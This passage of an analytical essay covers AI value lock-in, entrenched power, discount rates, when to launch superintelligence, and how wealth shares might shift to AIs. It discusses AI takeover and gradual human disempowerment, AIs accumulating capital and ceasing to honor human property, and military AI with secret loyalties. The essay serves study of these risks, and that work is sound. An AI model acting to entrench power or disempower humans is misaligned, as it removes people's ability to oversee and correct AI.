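Values might also become fixed without anyone intending it. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, modeled how a population's social norms change when people use AI frequently. They found a risk of value lock-in when developers align AI with people's present values and don't update it as those values change. The finding comes from equations and simulations, so it describes a possible mechanism but doesn't measure how strong the effect would be in a real society.

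Concentrated power makes all these dangers worse. MacAskill fears that whoever ends up ruling the world is unusually likely to be a sadist or psychopath, and would never have to listen to an opposing argument. Even a benign world government would lack the pressure to improve that countries get from competing with each other. He adds that several powers could each last indefinitely if defending territory became much easier than attacking it.

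These cases show that humanity's share is an incomplete measure of success. If one man controlled every reachable galaxy, humanity's share would be 100% even though almost every human would have nothing.

### Ten years, then twenty, then forty

A group could secure power for a million years in stages. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can make it very likely that they stay in office for 10 years. During those years, they develop the means to stay for another 20, and then use those 20 years to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The decisive moment could therefore come well before anyone has the technology for permanent rule, and he thinks a group could probably reach escape velocity today.

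If each period is twice as long as the one before, n periods last

10 × (2ⁿ − 1) years

Seventeen periods are enough to pass a million years, but the leaders have to succeed in every one. With a 90% chance of success in each period, they would have a 17% chance of completing all seventeen.

They would do much better if their chance of losing power were 10% in the first period and halved in each period after that. They would then have about an 81% chance of never losing it. Escape velocity requires the risk in each period to keep falling, even though the periods get longer. Past rulers did not manage this for long. AI might make it possible for the reasons that *AGI and Lock-in* gives, so the case for escape velocity depends on that technical argument more than it seems to in the simple story.

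MacAskill's most hopeful example is the US Constitution, which has helped to preserve the founders' liberal values for more than two centuries. If the United States were first to build superintelligence and based its AI-enforced institutions on those values, the founders would have influenced the very distant future without knowing that AI would exist. The example also counts against Barnett's scepticism about long-range planning, but only if the most important step happens and those values do become the basis of AI-enforced institutions.

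### How much this century might settle

MacAskill expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in the future's value. Variance measures how widely possible outcomes are spread around their average. He attributes most of this reduction to causes other than extinction and AI takeover.

Suppose only two futures are possible, one good and one worthless, and each is equally likely. Removing a third of the variance could mean learning enough by 2100 to put the probability of one of them at 79%. It could also mean a one-in-three chance that this century completely settles which one happens and a two-in-three chance that it settles nothing.

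On either reading, a great deal would be left to decide in later centuries. MacAskill's estimate is a personal judgement, not derived from a model. It supports treating the next few decades as unusually important, but not as the last chance to influence anything.

### Why Hanson expects change to continue

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, Robin Hanson argues that immortality does not make values stable. Firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members, but their values often change greatly. Software is also immortal, but its makers keep changing it, and it tends to stop working well as it ages.

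*AGI and Lock-in*, which appeared a year later, answers part of this. Firms change partly because new people replace the old ones, while an institution of AIs could keep the same minds and check them against the originals. Old software is a better comparison than firms. It usually fails because the systems around it have changed, even though its code is the same. Similarly, a stored AI might keep its founders' values perfectly but become useless in a world it no longer understood. An institution could prevent this by controlling how fast the world changed, but it would again have to dominate everyone else to do so.

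Hanson largely agrees with Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman about this requirement. He thinks lasting control needs a single power that takes over the world, and he doubts that one AI project will suddenly get far enough ahead to do so. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume instead that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution. Their scenario doesn't need one project to pull ahead suddenly, but the agreement would be very hard to reach.

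Hanson also expects Earth's civilisation to meet competing aliens in roughly a billion years, so he says the question is not about "forever". This hardly weakens the case for acting now, since a billion years of bad government would still be worth preventing.

### Karnofsky's doubts about his own argument

Holden Karnofsky argued in a series of essays that this could be the most important century in history, partly because AI might let societies stay the same for billions of years. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he calls his discussion of this kind of lock-in, which relied on informal notes by Riedel, "pretty hand-wavy". Parts of *AGI and Lock-in* grew out of an unfinished report by Riedel, according to its forum summary, so that work fills some of the gap Karnofsky identified.

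Karnofsky thinks technology could remove most causes of change, including death, natural disasters and governments' limited control over their own people. He thinks the exception might be competition between societies, because a government with perfect control at home can still lose a war. That competition might end if the first country to automate science gained the equivalent of several centuries' lead, or if the great powers divided the galaxy by treaty.

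If competition continued, the result might still be predictable, because the hardest-working and most aggressive minds could gradually take over the galaxy and do little except gather resources. Karnofsky contrasts this with two other futures. In one, governments deliberately lock in an outcome. In the other, the future stays free and unpredictable, perhaps because people took steps to protect its variety. He argues that if this century determines which of the three happens, then this century is extremely important, even if the outcome is the unpredictable future.

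That defense supports the claim that this century is important, but it helps much less with choosing a policy. If the future stayed unpredictable, most of our specific actions would stop mattering, except whatever had kept the future open. Karnofsky says he is "far from confident" about lock-in and thinks most of his case holds without it, because humans would still have only one chance to shape the handover to a very different kind of society.

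### Possible but perhaps unlikely

*AGI and Lock-in* mainly argues that people could build an institution whose goals they could never change. That conclusion would hold even if nobody wanted to build one, and the paper allows that perhaps almost no one would. People who use the paper to argue for urgency need a further claim about what people are likely to choose.

The paper gives some reasons to expect that people will try to make their values or institutions last. Authoritarian leaders have often wanted lasting influence, and a libertarian group might want to protect freedom permanently. People might also want some stability to stay safe. If AGI made wars and revolutions happen much faster, a person could live through centuries' worth of upheaval in an ordinary lifetime. Once governments had paid for systems that could keep the peace for decades, making those systems last much longer might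 cost little more.

MacAskill points to many historical attempts to destroy opposing beliefs. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 people, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. In another of his examples, Mary I of England burned Protestants, but Elizabeth I was executing Catholics soon afterwards. These cases are good evidence that rulers will try to entrench their values, but also that the next ruler often reverses them. The prediction for AI holds only if rulers keep trying and their successors stop undoing the results.

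Even if the chance of lock-in is small each year, the cumulative chance becomes large given enough time. If the yearly chance is 1 in 1,000 and nobody can reverse a lock-in, the probability of one within 1,000 years is 63%. Karnofsky likewise notes that an open society has to keep choosing openness, while a few years of a different policy could close it permanently. This is a good reason to expect lock-in eventually, but it doesn't show that it will come this century.

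Even a small chance of very long-lasting influence could matter because, as Tarsney showed, it can dominate the expected value. But a lasting effect is worth pursuing only if it is likely to be good. MacAskill's arguments that effects could last are much better than his arguments that we can tell which ones will be good, and Barnett's doubts are mostly about whether we can tell.

### Keeping options open

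One response to this uncertainty is to avoid choosing a final goal. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill uses "viatopia" for a society on track for a future close to the best possible one, even if none of its members know what that future looks like. He compares such a society to lost travelers who climb to high ground before deciding where to go.

He contrasts this with designing a utopia, which has usually produced something later generations found horrible, and with solving the most urgent problems one at a time. The piecemeal approach is no help in deciding whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to become wiser. A viatopia would need wealth, knowledge, very little risk of catastrophe and ways for people to be persuaded by better ideas. The long reflection is one version of a viatopia.

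Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) suggests steps to take now. Governments could make a coup harder by buying military AI from several suppliers, requiring it to obey the law and testing it for secret loyalty to one person. Countries could postpone decisions about who owns resources in space. They could also try to slow the intelligence explosion to give institutions more time to respond.

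MacAskill also wants major new laws and institutions to expire, perhaps after 20 years, unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson similarly told Madison that every constitution should lapse after 19 years because the earth belongs to the living. A modern precedent is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. It began under temporary agreements, which helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Negotiations for permanent agreements started after five years, and those agreements took effect four years later.

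A pause in AI development could grow in the same way. In one scenario in Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, the leading country stops frontier development for one month, finds that it needs longer and extends the pause. In another, it invites every country to spend a month writing a constitution for the world after AGI, and they agree on a temporary one that lasts a year. MacAskill thinks a month is much easier to obtain than several decades, and that it could lead to thousands of years of reflection if people decided they needed them. A supporter of Nesov's 1,000-year delay could therefore start by asking for a one-month pause.

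This uses escape velocity for a better purpose, as MacAskill says, and it carries some of the same danger. Leaders who can extend a one-month emergency whenever they think it wise may never give up their emergency powers. An expiry date protects people only if someone other than those leaders can refuse to renew the arrangement.

Hanson goes further. He thinks any central power strong enough to protect a long reflection or limit competition between countries could itself cause the lock-in it was meant to prevent. In his book, MacAskill called a version of this problem the "lock-in paradox", because a society may have to lock in some institutions to prevent a worse lock-in of values. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest making an institution stable against everything except sources of change that people endorse, such as voting. That is the right aim, but the institution would have to be nearly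 impossible to overthrow and still give up power after losing a vote.

Keeping options open preserves bad options too, so the policy helps only if later people choose better than we would. MacAskill relies on debate and reflection to bring that about. He warns that many of his suggestions may prove misguided or even harmful. Some conflict with each other, such as speeding up AI in democracies and slowing the intelligence explosion. He tries to combine these two by having democracies build a large lead and then use it to slow down at the critical time, which resembles Bostrom's plan to hurry first and pause later.

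### Why the earliest dates don't deserve all the attention

Even if the next few decades could settle so much, it may not be best to prepare only for AI that arrives very soon. The usual argument for doing so is that fewer people have prepared for early arrival and that an AI takeover is more likely if AI arrives early. MacAskill and Mia Taylor question this argument in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), which compares worlds where AI fully automates its own research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

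More time would let people learn more and gather more resources. The effective altruism movement, which funds much of this work, has grown by 10% to 25% a year. Eight more years at those rates would make it two to six times as large.

Preventing a takeover is also worth more if the future without one is likely to be good. MacAskill and Taylor each estimated the chances of overcoming four obstacles to a nearly ideal future, assuming AI doesn't take over. Each of the four estimates in the table assumes success in the rows above it, so the last row is the product of all four.

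| Chance of | Taylor: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding rule by fewer than 20 people | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Giving power to people with good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures of reflection or bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
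| Clearing all four obstacles | 21% | 27% | 16% | 4.4% | 6.8% | 4.2% |

(The note gives Taylor's 2045 result as 14%, but her four estimates multiply to about 16%.)

Both authors found 2035 the most promising date for an intelligence explosion. An earlier one would probably be faster and give institutions less warning, making it easier for a few people to seize power. By 2045, China would be more likely to lead in AI, which both think would increase the risk of extreme concentration of power. By their estimates, cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 world is worth as much as cutting it by about 1.3 or 1.5 points in the 2027 world.

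The ranking is fragile. MacAskill and Taylor agree that 2027 could have come first under a slightly different model, or if they had done the same exercise on another day. MacAskill's overall estimates are also about a quarter of Taylor's or less, mainly because he is much more pessimistic about whose values will prevail.

MacAskill and Taylor's advice therefore depends on what a person can contribute. Researchers who already understand the problem can probably do most to prevent an AI takeover by preparing for advanced AI to arrive early. Donors may do better to plan for it arriving around 2035, when there should be more good projects to fund. Efforts to improve a future that humans still control, such as preventing coups, matter only if there is no AI takeover. MacAskill and Taylor think humans are more likely to avoid one if AI arrives later, so they tentatively suggest planning those efforts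 for an arrival in 2045.

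## How much weight to give to later years and later people

Whether someone can accept a very long wait for superintelligence depends on how much weight they give to later lives. They can if they value a life in the year 3000 as much as a life today, but not if they discount it by 3% per year, because a life 1,000 years away would then count for less than a trillionth of a life today. Economists have argued about such discounting for a century, first over how much a country should save and later over climate change, and most of what they learned also applies to AI.

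### Discounting goods and discounting wellbeing

A discount rate is the yearly rate at which a benefit loses value as it moves further into the future. At a constant rate r, a benefit t years away has a weight of e^(−rt). Economists usually build the rate from a rule named after Frank Ramsey, who published his theory of saving in 1928:

r = δ + ηg

- δ is the rate of pure time preference, which Bostrom writes as ρ.
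- g is the yearly growth of consumption per person.
- η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

If consumption rises by 1%, an extra dollar does about η% less good. So when consumption grows at a rate of g a year, the value of an extra dollar falls at a rate of ηg a year, plus any pure time preference.

In *Discounting for climate change*, Greaves describes a thought experiment that helps to put a number on η. A person carries money in a leaky bucket from someone with £50,000 to someone with £20,000. If the largest leak they would accept is 60%, their η is 1, and if it is 84%, their η is 2.

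Small differences in these numbers can greatly change how much future harm counts today. In his 2007 review of climate policy for the British government, Nicholas Stern used δ = 0.1%, η = 1 and g = 1.3%, which gives a discount rate of 1.4%. William Nordhaus used δ = 1%, η = 2 and g = 2%, which gives 5%. A thousand dollars of climate damage a century from now is worth $247 today at Stern's rate and less than $7 at Nordhaus's. Greaves traces their disagreement about how fast to cut emissions almost entirely to this difference in discount rates.

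The growth term applies to dollars, not wellbeing. If people in 2126 are seven times as rich as we are, another $100 will do them less good than it would do us, but a headache will hurt them just as much. In arguments about AI, we mostly compare lives or years of life, so we should discount only by δ. An economist's 5% includes the growth term, so applying it to future deaths gives those deaths less weight partly because the people are richer.

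The growth term also can't apply for long, because the cosmic endowment is finite and growth of 2% a year would make people 400 million times as rich after 1,000 years.

### Is it wrong to care less about later people?

Ramsey called pure time preference "ethically indefensible", and most moral philosophers agree with him. They argue that a person's pain matters equally whenever it occurs. At a discount rate of 1% a year, the death of one person today would outweigh the deaths of eight billion people about 2,300 years from now.

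The economist Tyler Cowen added a less obvious argument against a positive δ. Suppose Sarah could live either in this century or in the next, her life would go slightly better in the next, and nobody else would be affected. The later life seems clearly preferable, since it is better for her and worse for no one. Yet if δ is positive, the later life can count as worse simply because it comes later.

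Discounting also has awkward implications for the past. If it extends to the past at the same rate, a death 1,000 years ago was about 20,000 times as bad as one today. If it applies only to the future, people can foresee that they will regret their choices. Greaves gives the example of Ben, who takes 60% off the value of a doughnut for each day he has to wait. On Monday he chooses one doughnut on Tuesday over two on Wednesday. By Wednesday he values both days equally and wishes he had chosen two.

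People are impatient in their own lives, and on some theories of welfare we should respect whatever people want. *Why zero temporal discounting within a life is less plausible* (2019), a post on Marginal Revolution, the blog Cowen co-writes, accepts this as a reason to discount within one life. That reason doesn't extend to later generations, because other people would bear the consequences of our impatience.

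Kenneth Arrow defended pure time preference by arguing that morality lets us favor those close to us. He also thought that without it, morality would demand too much. He calculated that, under plausible assumptions, a generation that gave equal weight to all later ones would have to save more than two thirds of its income. Greaves points out that this sacrifice would also benefit people richer than those making it, so the complaint that morality demands too much is more persuasive here than when the rich object to helping the poor.

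Arrow's complaint applies well to a wait of centuries for superintelligence, because everyone now alive would give up the chance of a much longer life to benefit people with wealth we can barely imagine. But Cowen and the philosopher Derek Parfit replied that we can value later lives equally without being obliged to maximize total value. That seems the better answer. A limit on how much we can be asked to sacrifice protects us equally whether the beneficiaries live in 200 years or in 20,000, so it gives no reason to count the later group for less.

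Mogensen (2019), in *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?*, develops the argument from closeness into what he calls discounting for kinship. We may favor our children over strangers, and our grandchildren to a lesser degree, since the tie weakens with every generation. Parfit had objected that family ties don't matter when we inflict grave harm. Mogensen answers that they do seem to matter, because most of us would understand a father who refused to divert a runaway trolley from five people onto his daughter.

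Mogensen admits that each of us has such ties to only some future people, and that a stranger in 2300 is as much a stranger to us as one in 2100. He thinks this problem largely disappears when humanity decides collectively, as it does about the climate, because the next generation as a whole descends from the present one.

Parfit's other objection, the one that matters most for AI, was that kinship would justify only a discount rate that declines over time. Family ties can weaken only until our descendants are as distant from us as strangers, and strangers still count for something. Suppose we give people after the year 2500 a thousandth of the weight we give our children. The 10²³ biological humans who might live around the stars of the local supercluster would then count as much as 10²⁰ of our children. Kinship can therefore justify favoring the next few generations, but not a constant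 discount rate, which would eventually shrink the weight of any number of people to almost nothing.

Other economists discount for a technical reason. If the future never ends, its total undiscounted wellbeing may be undefined, which makes policies hard to rank. Partha Dasgupta replied that any positive rate, however small, solves the problem. A rate of one in a trillion would be enough, and it would hardly affect a choice about the next million years.

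### What economists and philosophers recommend

In *Philosophers and Economists Can Agree on the Intergenerational Discount Rate*, Nesje, Drupp and colleagues compared the views of 197 economists and 29 philosophers who had published on discounting. They asked about projects with a horizon of at least 100 years.

| | Economists | Philosophers |
|---|---|---|
| Median rate on goods (r) | 2.0% | 2.4% |
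| Mean rate on goods (r) | 2.27% | 2.27% |
| Median pure time preference (δ) | 0.5% | 0% |
| Mean pure time preference (δ) | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| Share who put δ at zero | 25% | 64% |
| Comfortable recommending r = 2% | 77% | All but one |

Economists and philosophers agree on 2%, but only 15 of the 29 philosophers gave any numbers. The 2% is a discount rate for goods, and an economist can reach it with no pure time preference by expecting 2% growth and setting η at 1. The two groups differ on δ, the rate of pure time preference, which is the number that matters for lives.

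Some respondents in both groups accepted a positive δ only because civilisation might not survive to enjoy the benefits. Stern used 0.1% for the same reason, to allow for extinction from causes other than climate change. Someone can use such a rate and still care fully about later people if they exist, because the rate reflects only the chance that they won't.

Nordhaus thought economists should base the discount rate on the returns investors actually get. One can defend this as democratic, because market rates reflect how much people choose to save. But how little people save for their own old age doesn't show how much they think their great-grandchildren matter, and people who aren't born yet can't affect today's market rates.

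### What happens when nobody knows the rate

Uncertainty about the right rate does not justify using the average of the candidates. Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, showed that one should average the weights that the possible rates produce. Suppose the true rate is equally likely to be 1% or 7%. Then the weight on a benefit 200 years away is

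(e^(−0.01 × 200) + e^(−0.07 × 200)) / 2 ≈ (0.135 + 0.0000008) / 2 ≈ 0.068

A constant rate of about 1.35% would give the same weight. The 7% scenario adds almost nothing to that weight, because at 7% anything that happens in 200 years is worth almost nothing today. The table compares this with a rate known to be 4%.

| Years ahead | Value today of $1,000 at 4% | Value if 1% and 7% are equally likely | Equivalent constant rate |
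|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $670 | $701 | 3.56% |
| 50 | $135 | $318 | 2.29% |
| 100 | $18 | $184 | 1.69% |
| 200 | $0.34 | $68 | 1.35% |
| 1,000 | Almost nothing | $0.02 | 1.07% |

The result holds only if rates persist, because high and low years would cancel out if each year's rate were drawn independently. Cropper, Arrow and colleagues (2014), in *Should Governments Use a Declining Discount Rate in Project Analysis?*, therefore require future rates to be positively correlated. *Discounting the Distant Future* (2000) uses two centuries of American interest rates to measure the effect of this persistence.

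Christian Gollier found a puzzle in Weitzman's method. If one carries all costs and benefits forward to a future date instead of back to the present, the same averaging makes the highest rate dominate. According to Greaves, economists now broadly agree that something like Weitzman's conclusion is right, though they don't agree on exactly why. The British government already uses a discount rate that falls over time, reaching 1% for effects more than 200 years away.

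The same arithmetic applies to doubts about ethics, if we may average over moral views as we do over forecasts. Someone who is 90% sure that δ should be 1% and 10% sure that it should be zero would then give people in the year 3000, or in the year 300,000, at least a tenth of full weight. Philosophers dispute whether such averaging makes sense, and some think a person should act on the view she finds most likely. In this example, she would then ignore the far future, whereas if she averaged, her 10% doubt would almost entirely determine her choice.

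Discount rates that are lower for later years can also make plans unstable. Bostrom compares the extreme case to a swimmer who decides to swim and then balks at the cold water, as if he discounted the future at 50% a minute. People who discount the next few years steeply, and later years hardly at all, may keep finding that next year is a better time to launch superintelligence.

### Fast growth that most people miss

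If AI made economies grow very quickly, the Ramsey rule would seem to imply that we should do almost nothing for people a generation from now. Suppose average income grows by 20% a year for 20 years, to about 55 times its starting level. With η = 1 and no pure time preference, the discount rate is 20%, and an extra dollar after those 20 years does about one fifty-fifth as much good as a dollar now.

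But suppose 1% of people receive all of this growth and everyone else's income stays flat. For the other 99%, an extra dollar will do as much good in 20 years as it does today. A project that paid everyone the same amount in 20 years would keep 99% of its value, so its discount rate should be about 0.05% a year, not 20%. The people whose incomes grow slowest largely determine the average, just as the lowest rates do when Weitzman averages over uncertain rates.

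Greaves criticises the standard framework for treating everyone alive at the same time as equally rich. If the framework accounts for differences in income, a strong dislike of inequality can be a reason to do more for the future, because some future people will be poorer than those who pay.

Market rates would be a very bad guide in such a world. The incomes of the lucky 1% would grow by about 43% a year, so they would want a return of that size before saving another dollar. Interest rates could then be very high even though an extra dollar would be worth as much to most people as before.

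Permanent disempowerment could produce an extreme version of this inequality. If AIs owned nearly everything and humanity lived on a fixed allowance, the world economy might grow for millions of years while g for humans stayed at zero. We could not then justify giving up humanity's share on the grounds that our descendants will be richer than we are.

### How long to wait if everyone counts

The Ramsey rule is valid only for small changes to an otherwise settled future. A decision about when to launch superintelligence could change everything that follows, so we have to compare whole futures.

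Let V be the value of the future after a successful launch, counting everyone who will ever live. Life before the launch adds so little by comparison that the calculation can ignore it. As in Bostrom's models for people now alive, p is the current risk of catastrophe at launch and s is the rate at which safety work reduces it. But r now stands for the rate at which V shrinks while people wait. It is the sum of the yearly chance that some other catastrophe ends civilisation first, the share of galaxies that moves out of reach each year (one part in five billion), and any pure time preference. It doesn't include the growth term, because V measures wellbeing.

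One more year of waiting makes the launch safer:

gain = s × p × V

But it also shrinks what a successful launch would be worth:

cost = r × (1 − p) × V

Waiting pays as long as the gain is larger. The two are equal, and it is time to launch, when

p = r / (s + r)

If the initial risk is 20% and falls by 1% a year, s is about 0.01005. When r is 0.001% a year, the launch should wait until the risk falls to a threshold of about 0.1%, which takes ln(0.2 / 0.001) / 0.01005, or about 530 years. When r is 0.1% a year, the threshold is 9% and the wait is 79 years. When r is 1% a year, the threshold is 50%. The initial risk is already below that, so the launch should happen at once.

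| r, the yearly loss from waiting | Wait if risk falls 0.1% a year | Wait if risk falls 1% a year | Wait if risk falls 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00000002% (lost galaxies only) | 13,800 years | 1,600 years | 175 years |
| 0.0001% | 5,300 years | 760 years | 94 years |
| 0.001% | 3,000 years | 530 years | 73 years |
| 0.01% | 790 years | 300 years | 51 years |
| 0.1% | None | 79 years | 29 years |
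| 1% | None | None | 8 years |

A little pure time preference (δ) removes the case for a long wait. If launching advanced AI now carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, and that risk falls by 1% of its value each year, any yearly discount rate r above 0.25% favors launching immediately. The median economist's δ of 0.5% is twice that. The median philosopher's δ is zero, which leaves only the galaxies lost by waiting and the danger of other catastrophes as reasons to hurry. Stern's figure of 0.1% a year for the danger of other catastrophes gives a wait of 79 years.

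Estimating the starting risk at 95% instead of 20% lengthens the best wait by only about 155 years at 1% yearly progress, whatever the value of r in the first four rows. Nesov's 1,000-year wait therefore depends more on slow progress than on pessimism about today's AI. With a 95% starting risk and progress of only 0.5% a year, 1,000 years would be the best wait if r were about 0.003%.

Missing the best date by centuries also matters little. The next table assumes a 20% starting risk, 1% yearly progress and an r of 0.001%, all of it from other catastrophes.

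| Wait | Chance that civilisation survives and the launch succeeds |
|---|---|
| None | 80.0% |
| 50 years | 87.9% |
| 100 years | 92.6% |
| 200 years | 97.1% |
| 530 years | 99.4% |
| 1,000 years | 99.0% |

A 200-year pause would bring nearly all of the benefit, so supporters of the impersonal view who doubt that humanity could pause for a millennium would lose little by asking for 200 years instead.

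Binder published a model with the same result in 2021. As Bostrom summarises it, humanity weighs the ongoing risk of staying in a dangerous state against the one-off risk of launching superintelligence, and should launch when the proportional growth rate of the chance of success falls to the background rate of extinction risk. The chance of success is 1 − p, so this condition is s × p / (1 − p) = r, which rearranges to the rule above.

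The rule also shows why governments might launch too early. A government that feared defeat in war might put its own chance of destruction at 1% a year, even if the risk to humanity were only 0.001% a year. If safety improved by 1% a year, that government would accept a 50% risk at launch, while humanity as a whole should accept only 0.1%. Safety research that cut the risk from 70% to 45% could then do harm by leading the government to launch.

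Bostrom's model for existing people leads to nearly the same formula. As life after the launch becomes better without limit, his threshold approaches (m₀ + ρ) / (m₀ + ρ + s), where m₀ is an individual's yearly chance of dying. Both groups want to reach the same future, but they face different risks before it arrives. A person with 40 expected years left has a 2.5% chance of dying each year, while civilisation continues as its members die and are replaced.

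Under the impersonal rule, if safety work stalls completely, s is zero and the threshold rises to 100%, so humanity should launch even at a 99% risk of extinction. This is hard to accept. The reasoning is that some other disaster will eventually end civilisation on Earth, and a 1% chance of settling the galaxies is worth more than everything that could happen here before then. A reader who rejects this probably thinks the remaining future on Earth should have more than negligible weight, or distrusts small chances of vast rewards, as Tarsney does.

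Harris, in *Summary*, reports Thorstad's finding that the greater the danger of an existential catastrophe, the weaker the case for working to prevent one. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) likewise argues that acknowledging extinction risk weakens the incentive to prevent it. If civilisation faces a 0.1% risk of ending every year indefinitely, it can expect to last another 1,000 years, so surviving this century gains far less than a billion years. The waiting rule avoids this problem only by assuming that a successful launch makes civilisation safe. On that assumption, among people who care about the long run, those who think humanity is in great danger from nuclear war or engineered diseases have more reason to want superintelligence early.

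### Growth against the risk of extinction

Charles Jones's 2024 model, which Bostrom describes briefly, examines the same trade-off through economic growth. A planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of killing everyone, and the best length of time depends heavily on η.

A simpler gamble shows why. Suppose an AI would either permanently multiply everyone's consumption or kill everyone, and people value a year of life at six times what they consume in it. The table gives the highest risk of death at which the gamble is worth taking.

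| Consumption multiplied by | Highest acceptable risk, η = 1 | Highest acceptable risk, η = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 8% |
| 10 | 28% | 13% |
| 100 | 43% | 14% |
| 1,000,000 | 70% | 14% |

When η is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, so a large enough gain in consumption can justify almost any risk. When η is 2, wellbeing has an upper limit, and people who are already comfortable can't gain much however rich they become.

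Jones also found that people should tolerate far more risk if AI lowers death rates, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra purchases do. Under the same assumptions, doubling everyone's remaining lifespan would justify a 50% risk at either value of η. The case for haste is therefore much stronger if AI would improve medicine than if it would only increase wealth.

In earlier work, Jones argued that safety is a luxury good. As people get richer, another purchase means less to them, while another year of life means as much as before, so they should spend a growing share of their income on staying alive. In 2020, Leopold Aschenbrenner applied this to existential risk, suggesting that humanity may be rich enough to build doomsday technologies but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on preventing their use. If so, faster growth could shorten the dangerous period. This is a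 good argument against a pause that stops ordinary growth, but it supports an early superintelligence only if the resulting growth arrives before the danger does.

### Investing for later

People who care about the distant future can also save money for their successors to spend. *Why wait?* (2026) distinguishes decisions that have a single best date from decisions about how to divide a stock each year between present use and investment. Launching superintelligence, which humanity can do only once, is the first kind of decision, and a charitable fund makes the second kind when it chooses how much to spend each year.

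The economist Philip Trammell has argued that patient donors should often invest for a long time. Under the Ramsey rule, if most savers have a pure time preference of 1% a year, they will demand a return of 1% + ηg. A donor with no pure time preference needs only ηg, to make up for later recipients being richer. The donor's advantage is the extra 1%, which increases the good the money can do each year. After a century, the fund could do 2.7 times as much good as it could today, and after 1,000 years about 22,000 times as much.

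Few funds last that long. Governments may tax or seize the money, and later trustees may spend it on themselves. If such losses average more than 1% a year, they cancel the advantage.

The donor also has to ask whether the present offers unusually good opportunities. MacAskill once argued that our generation is very unlikely to be the most influential of all that may ever live, so anyone who thinks it is needs strong evidence. Even if he is right, spending now makes sense as long as opportunities are disappearing faster than the fund's advantage grows.

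MacAskill more recently estimated that events this century will remove about a third of the variance in the future's value. If we roughly equate this with money losing a third of its influence by 2100, the loss is about half a percent a year, and a fund that gains 1% a year should keep most of its money invested. If there is instead a 30% chance that some lock-in within 20 years leaves nothing to influence, the loss is about 1.8% a year, and the fund should spend. Two people who both give later generations full weight can therefore disagree about whether to spend or invest this year.

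AI could also raise the return on capital far above its historical levels, and a fund that owned part of the AI industry might then grow enormously. That would help only if AIs, or whoever controlled them, still honored human property, including the fund's shares, once they no longer needed to.

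## Whether an early share of resources lasts

Owning 1% of the world's wealth in the year 1000 gave a family almost no predictable influence over the world today. If wealth held around the arrival of AGI fades in the same way, humanity's first share hardly matters. But Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation* (2014) that the distribution of resources soon after human-level AI arrives could have very long-lasting consequences.

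### Why old fortunes faded

Christiano starts with a model he calls naive. Each year's resources produce the next year's, and whoever controls resources also controls what they produce. Owners who reinvest everything keep their share forever, so someone with 1% of the world today could still have 1% in a thousand years. Those who spend some of their income slowly fall behind, until the most patient owners hold nearly everything.

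Historically, early shares of resources have not lasted. Christiano argues that this is because people have always been the most important resource, and nobody can fully control the next generation. He gives four ways this reduces fortunes over time, and expects AI to reverse each one.

| Why an early share faded | What AI might change |
|---|---|
| Children often reject their parents' values | Owners can choose the values of the AIs they build |
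| Most income goes to wages, so 1% of capital earns only about 0.3% of world output | Whoever owns the machines also owns the labor |
| Governments tax or confiscate large fortunes | AIs that share the owner's values may gain political representation |
| Owners die, and their successors want different things | The same AI manager, or copies of it, can serve indefinitely |

The third row is the least convincing, because human majorities could still tax the owners of machines heavily if AIs never get a vote. The other three rows depend on owners being able to give AIs the values they want. Christiano warns that if owners can't do this, influence might shift to machines with alien values without any dramatic event. He considers his argument plausible but "very far from certain".

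### One percentage point a year

Shares stay constant in the naive model because every patient owner's capital grows at the same rate. Suppose instead that humans start with half of all capital, AIs own the other half, and AI-held capital grows one percentage point a year faster. After t years the human share is

1 / (1 + e^(0.01t))

The last column of the table assumes that human capital grows by 2% a year and AI capital by 3%.

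| Years | Human share | Human capital compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 47.5% | 1.2 times |
| 100 | 27% | 7.4 times |
| 1,000 | 0.0045% | 485 million times |

Someone looking ten years ahead would hardly notice the change. Over a century, humans lose almost half their share but become seven times as rich, which many people would call a success. Over 1,000 years, they lose nearly everything, in Nesov's sense, but become extremely rich.

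Whether an early share lasts depends on how much growth occurs rather than how many years pass. If human capital grew at 20% a year and AI capital at 30%, the human share would fall to 0.0045% in a century. The decline can't continue forever, because matter and energy eventually run out. Humanity's final share therefore depends on how far it falls behind before all of them are claimed.

A gap of one percentage point in growth rates could easily arise even if humans and AIs earned the same returns. Suppose all capital earns 10% a year, and humans spend 30% of their returns while AIs spend 20%. Humans' capital then grows by 7% a year and AIs' capital by 8%.

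But people could avoid most of this loss by limiting what they spend. If AIs reinvested everything and humans always spent 30% of their returns, the human share would fall from 50% to under 5% in a century. If humans kept their spending at its first-year level, their share would level off at about 41%, because that spending would become a tiny fraction of their growing wealth.

Humans might also lose capital to AIs through pay, bad bargains or fraud. Christiano considers a version of this worry, that lucky strangers pick up some of the gains from an owner's investments. He replies that in an AI economy these strangers are also a kind of capital, so someone who owns 1% of everything owns 1% of them too. His reply holds only while AIs are property. If 1% of humans' capital passed each year to AIs that owned themselves, humanity's share would shrink even faster than in the table.

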